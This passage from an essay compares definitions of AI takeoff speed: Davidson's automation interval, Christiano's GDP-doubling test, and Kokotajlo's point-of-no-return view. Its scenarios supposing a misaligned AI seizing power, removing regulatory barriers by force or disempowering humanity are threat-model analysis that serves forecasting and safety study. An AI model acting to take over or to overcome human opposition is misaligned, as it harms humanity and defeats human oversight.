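Davidson's Full Takeoff Model tracks world output as well as automation, so it gives a result under both definitions. The simulations with a median automation interval of 2.9 years also produced median doubling times for output, which Davidson lists for four dates:

| Years before full automation | Time output takes to double | Yearly growth this implies |
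|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.1 years | 3% |
| 5 | 8.4 years | 9% |
| 2 | 2.4 years | 33% |
| 1 | 0.7 years | 169% |

If growth speeds up smoothly between these dates, the first one-year doubling starts a little less than two years before full automation. In the four years before that doubling starts, output grows by about 75–85%, depending on how one estimates growth between the dates. This is just short of doubling, so the takeoff narrowly counts as fast. It misses Christiano's eight-year condition by more, since output grows by only about two-thirds in the eight years before the first two-year doubling.

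These figures are too rough to settle such a close result. Davidson took a separate median for each date, so perhaps no single simulation produces these doubling times. The model also leaves out deployment lags, the delays between AI being able to do a task and people using it for that task, so Davidson thinks the growth rates are too high. But the model also ignores AI's contribution to research outside AI and computer chips, which would increase growth.

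If growth accelerates steadily, the GDP-doubling definition gives Davidson's own forecast, with a couple of doubling-time ratios of 3 or 4, the opposite verdict from the simulations. Yet his median for the automation interval is three years, almost the same as in the simulations.

In this model, growth tends to rise abruptly when the automation interval is short, because AI starts doing each task as soon as it can. The *Takeoff speeds report* includes a simplified version in which every 1% of cognitive tasks that AI automates adds about half a percentage point to annual growth. If AI quickly went from automating less than 10% of tasks to more than 80%, output could go from doubling about every 20 years to doubling every two.

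### If AI output triples or quadruples each year

Christiano worked through a simpler case in a comment on the blog post *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. The post argues that AI could improve gradually but remain too small a part of the economy to affect GDP until just before it becomes transformative, when GDP would jump.

In Christiano's model, AI is a perfect substitute for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. Set human output at 1, and suppose AI output, A, multiplies by k every year. Total output is about to double within a year when

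1 + kA = 2(1 + A), which gives A = 1 ÷ (k − 2)

If AI output triples each year, the first one-year doubling of GDP begins when AI produces as much as people do. If it quadruples each year, the doubling begins when AI produces half as much as people do.

| Yearly growth of AI output | AI output at the start of the first one-year doubling | Growth of total output in the previous four years | Years for AI's share of output to go from 20% to 95% |
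|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2 | 185% | 4.7 |
| 3-fold | 1 | 98% | 3.9 |
| 4-fold | 0.5 | 50% | 3.1 |

If human output stays fixed, tripling falls just short of the doubling test, with four-year growth of 98%. Christiano also allows for growth in human output, and at 3% a year this raises the figure to about 119%, enough for a slow takeoff. With the same allowance, quadrupling reaches only 67%. The takeoff therefore changes from slow to fast somewhere just above k = 3, although moving from tripling to quadrupling shortens the time AI takes to go from 20% to 95% of output by only about ten months.

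In this model, AI's share of output is only a stand-in for automation. AI might be able to do every job from the beginning and still have a small share because there isn't much of it yet. The share never reaches 100%, so the table stops at 95%.

Christiano thought AI's economic output was already growing more than threefold a year when he wrote the comment. At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project estimated that AI revenue was growing fourfold a year. If revenue is a fair guide to output, that growth would have to last more than five years for AI's output to reach $50 trillion, which is about half of human output and the point where the one-year doubling begins. Christiano doubted that such growth would last, because some of it comes from rapidly rising investment, which gets harder to increase once companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

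He also expected AI and people to be more productive together than the simple sum implies. Weaker AI would then raise output earlier, which makes a slow takeoff more likely. He gave perhaps a 30% chance that one source of this extra productivity, the difference between short and long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow. Another commenter thought the benefit of combining AI and people was small enough to ignore, but agreed that a large one would make a slow takeoff likely.

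However, AI may work mostly on AI research. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress could speed up noticeably once AI did the work of millions of people, long before it did the work of billions.

Christiano thought the biggest question was how much revenue AI would bring in before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars, takeoff would very likely be slow. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the answer would depend heavily on how much value statisticians gave to speculative investment in AI.

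### Scarce equipment and slow adoption

In the Full Takeoff Model, output can lag far behind AI's abilities because machines and equipment do a fixed share of the work that neither people nor AI can take over. Davidson's "wild guess" is that unlimited AI able to do every cognitive task would raise world output only about sixfold if the amount of equipment stayed the same. The *Takeoff speeds report* gives about fourfold. But chip research would go about 100 times as fast.

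This limit matters for the doubling test because the two doublings in a slow takeoff together multiply output by four. If AI can raise output at most fourfold with existing equipment, the two doublings would require all of that increase, and the one-year doubling might not be completed until more factories and machines are built.

In the Full Takeoff Model, the stock of equipment takes many decades to start doubling every year. Davidson expects the real delay to be much shorter, because billions of AIs could design robot factories that reproduce themselves within a year.

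*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) analyses an economy in which AI can do all valuable work. Once AI has taken over the work essential for growth, expanding computing power drives output growth. The automation interval might be over by then, but the result of the doubling test could still depend on how quickly companies add computing power. People might also keep some less essential jobs indefinitely, so actual automation need never reach 100%.

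Deployment lags separate the two measures further. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson expects that if people succeed in aligning AI, its use will take about ten years to grow from 20% to more than 95% of tasks, much longer than the three years he expects for its abilities. New technologies usually take decades to affect GDP growth noticeably, and workers and organisations that stand to lose from AI will try to block it. Many people will also be reluctant to let AI make important decisions, such as how to run a government, even with strong evidence that it is safe.

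*Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* raises the possibility that governments will keep AI from changing fields such as housing and medicine. The world could then have very capable AI for years without getting much richer. According to the post, the same rules probably wouldn't stop people from using AI for safety research, so those years could still be valuable. If so, the doubling test would miss one of the main reasons for caring about takeoff speed.

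A deployment lag makes growth more gradual if it spreads adoption over a longer period than the improvements in AI took. If every new ability instead takes five years to reach the economy, output follows the same path five years later, and the result of the doubling test doesn't change.

Growth can also become *more* abrupt if adoption lags shrink as AI improves. Suppose AI that can do 20% of tasks appears in 2030 and takes five years to adopt, while AI that can do all of them appears in 2034 and takes one year. Both are adopted in 2035, so four years of AI progress affect the economy at once.

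Lags could shrink like this for several reasons. More capable AI needs less help from the people installing it, and it might persuade regulators, with good, honest arguments, to allow wider use. AI companies might also keep their best systems for their own research until progress slows, then try to sell superhuman AI to everyone at once. Misaligned AI could remove the barriers by force.

### Opposite results from the two definitions

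A short automation interval can be followed by gradual growth if firms adopt AI slowly and new factories take time to build. Suppose AI can readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks at the start of 2030 and all of them at the start of 2032. With slow adoption and construction, output doubles between 2032 and 2042, again by 2046, again by 2048 and once more by 2049. The automation interval is only two years, but takeoff is slow by the doubling test because the four-year doubling ends in 2046, two years before the one-year doubling starts.

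Suppose AI reaches 20% in 2030 but takes until 2045 to reach 100%. Strict rules keep it out of most workplaces during those 15 years, and output grows by 3% a year. The rules then collapse and output doubles during 2046. Output grew by only 13% in the previous four years, so the doubling test counts this takeoff as fast despite the long automation interval.

The first case is more plausible because it requires little more than the slow adoption that Davidson already expects if AI is aligned. The second requires governments around the world to hold back technology that could add $10 trillion a year to output, even though any country that allowed it would gain a large advantage. But takeoff would count as fast even if the barriers were much less effective. If output grew by 10% a year before the jump, it would rise by 46% in four years, less than half the increase needed for a doubling.

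### What if the point of no return comes first?

Daniel Kokotajlo, now a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, objected to measuring takeoff by output. He argued that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, which may come before output speeds up. Advances in AI cause both, but each may require different abilities and come after a different delay. AI has to spread through a huge number of businesses to accelerate the world economy, but it only has to overcome its opponents to seize power. Kokotajlo therefore thought that anyone who expects both at about the same time should have to explain why.

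Kokotajlo gave European colonialism as a precedent. By 1700, Europeans ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies and dominated the oceans, and this was already hard for anyone else to reverse. World output didn't accelerate strongly until around 1850. He warned against relying much on the comparison, since other historical analogies might fit as well or better.

He proposed calling a takeoff slower if the period before the point of no return has more of these five features: clear warnings, widespread awareness of the risk, many competing powers, variety among AI systems, and a world that is already changing in strange ways. He then described two scenarios in which this definition and the doubling test disagree.

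In one scenario, takeoff is slow by his definition but fast by the doubling test. Weaker AI is very profitable, there are plenty of warnings, and everyone is alarmed before a dangerous system exists. But inventions take several years to spread widely enough to affect world output, while a misaligned AI needs much less time to defeat its opponents. By the time the earlier robots and self-driving cars are in wide use, AI has invented far more powerful technology, so annual growth goes from 3% to 300% without a period at around 30% in between.

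In the other scenario, a government takes over its country's major computing centres and works with a leading company to build a human-level AI. The AI costs $10,000 for each hour of thought, so it does little for the economy, but it is clever enough to overcome its opponents. The point of no return passes quickly. Shortages of computing power and restrictions on the AI then hold growth back, and output doubles in four years before it doubles in one. This takeoff would count as slow under the doubling test, although people had very little time to react.

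The automation interval wouldn't help much in the second scenario either. If the AI costs $10,000 an hour and there aren't enough chips to replace a large part of the workforce, it might not be able to readily automate even 20% of cognitive tasks. The interval would then begin after the point of no return. Davidson suggests that measuring the time from AI that blatantly seeks power to AI that could cause an existential catastrophe might be useful, but his model can't straightforwardly forecast this.

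Christiano still expected output to accelerate first, according to Kokotajlo. He argued that developers can create and release AI products much faster than earlier kinds of products, so weaker AI could speed up the economy in the months or years before much better versions appeared. Kokotajlo found this helpful but didn't change his view significantly. The argument weakens the comparison with older technologies, but it holds only if businesses can adopt AI about as quickly as developers improve it.

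Davidson's estimates give Christiano some support. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, he gives about a 15% chance that AI will be able to disempower humanity before it has an economic impact of $3 trillion a year. He expects that by the time AI can disempower humanity, it will be capable of more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, while a $3 trillion impact corresponds to automating only about 6%. But $3 trillion is only about 3% of world output, roughly what ordinary growth adds in a year, so AI could easily have that impact without world output coming close to doubling in four years.

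In 2021, Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70% in the intuitive sense and about 85% by the doubling test. These figures imply at least a 15% chance of a takeoff that is fast by the doubling test but intuitively slow.

He gave the higher figure because of an argument by Rob Bensinger, then a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bensinger was describing what he thought Yudkowsky believed, and Yudkowsky confirmed it. The argument is that a slow takeoff requires many things to go right:

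- AI able to double the economy in four years has to be possible without leading to superintelligence in less than four years.
- Developers have to choose to build it before they build something stronger.
- People have to find many large economic uses for it.
- Regulators have to let them.
- The world has to survive long enough to see both doublings.

A long list of conditions makes a slow takeoff look less likely than it may be, because the conditions aren't independent. If AI could double the economy, investors would have a strong reason to fund it, and businesses would have one to look for uses and press regulators for permission. The last condition also counts partly against a fast takeoff, which requires output to double in one year. If AI destroys civilisation before it affects output, the takeoff is neither slow nor fast by the GDP definition.

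### When neither definition gives an answer

The doubling test gives no result if output never doubles in four years or less. The result is also unclear if growth levels off at, say, 30% a year. Output would then double about every 2.6 years, so a four-year doubling would occur but a one-year doubling would never follow. The same is true in Christiano's model if AI output only doubles each year or grows more slowly. It seems natural to call such a takeoff slow, but the test's wording doesn't make clear whether it counts as one.

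If AI takes over before output accelerates, the result of the GDP test depends on whether the AI's later activity counts as world output. Yudkowsky assumed that it does when he predicted a fast takeoff. Even in an ordinary boom, the test can't show that takeoff is fast until output has doubled within a year, which is too late to use the result to prepare.

The automation interval is undefined if AI passes 20% but never reaches 100%. This could happen because of a lasting ban on training more powerful systems, a catastrophe, or some cognitive work that AI can never do. At least a tenth of Davidson's main simulations don't reach full automation before 2100, and he excludes them from his figures for the length of takeoff.
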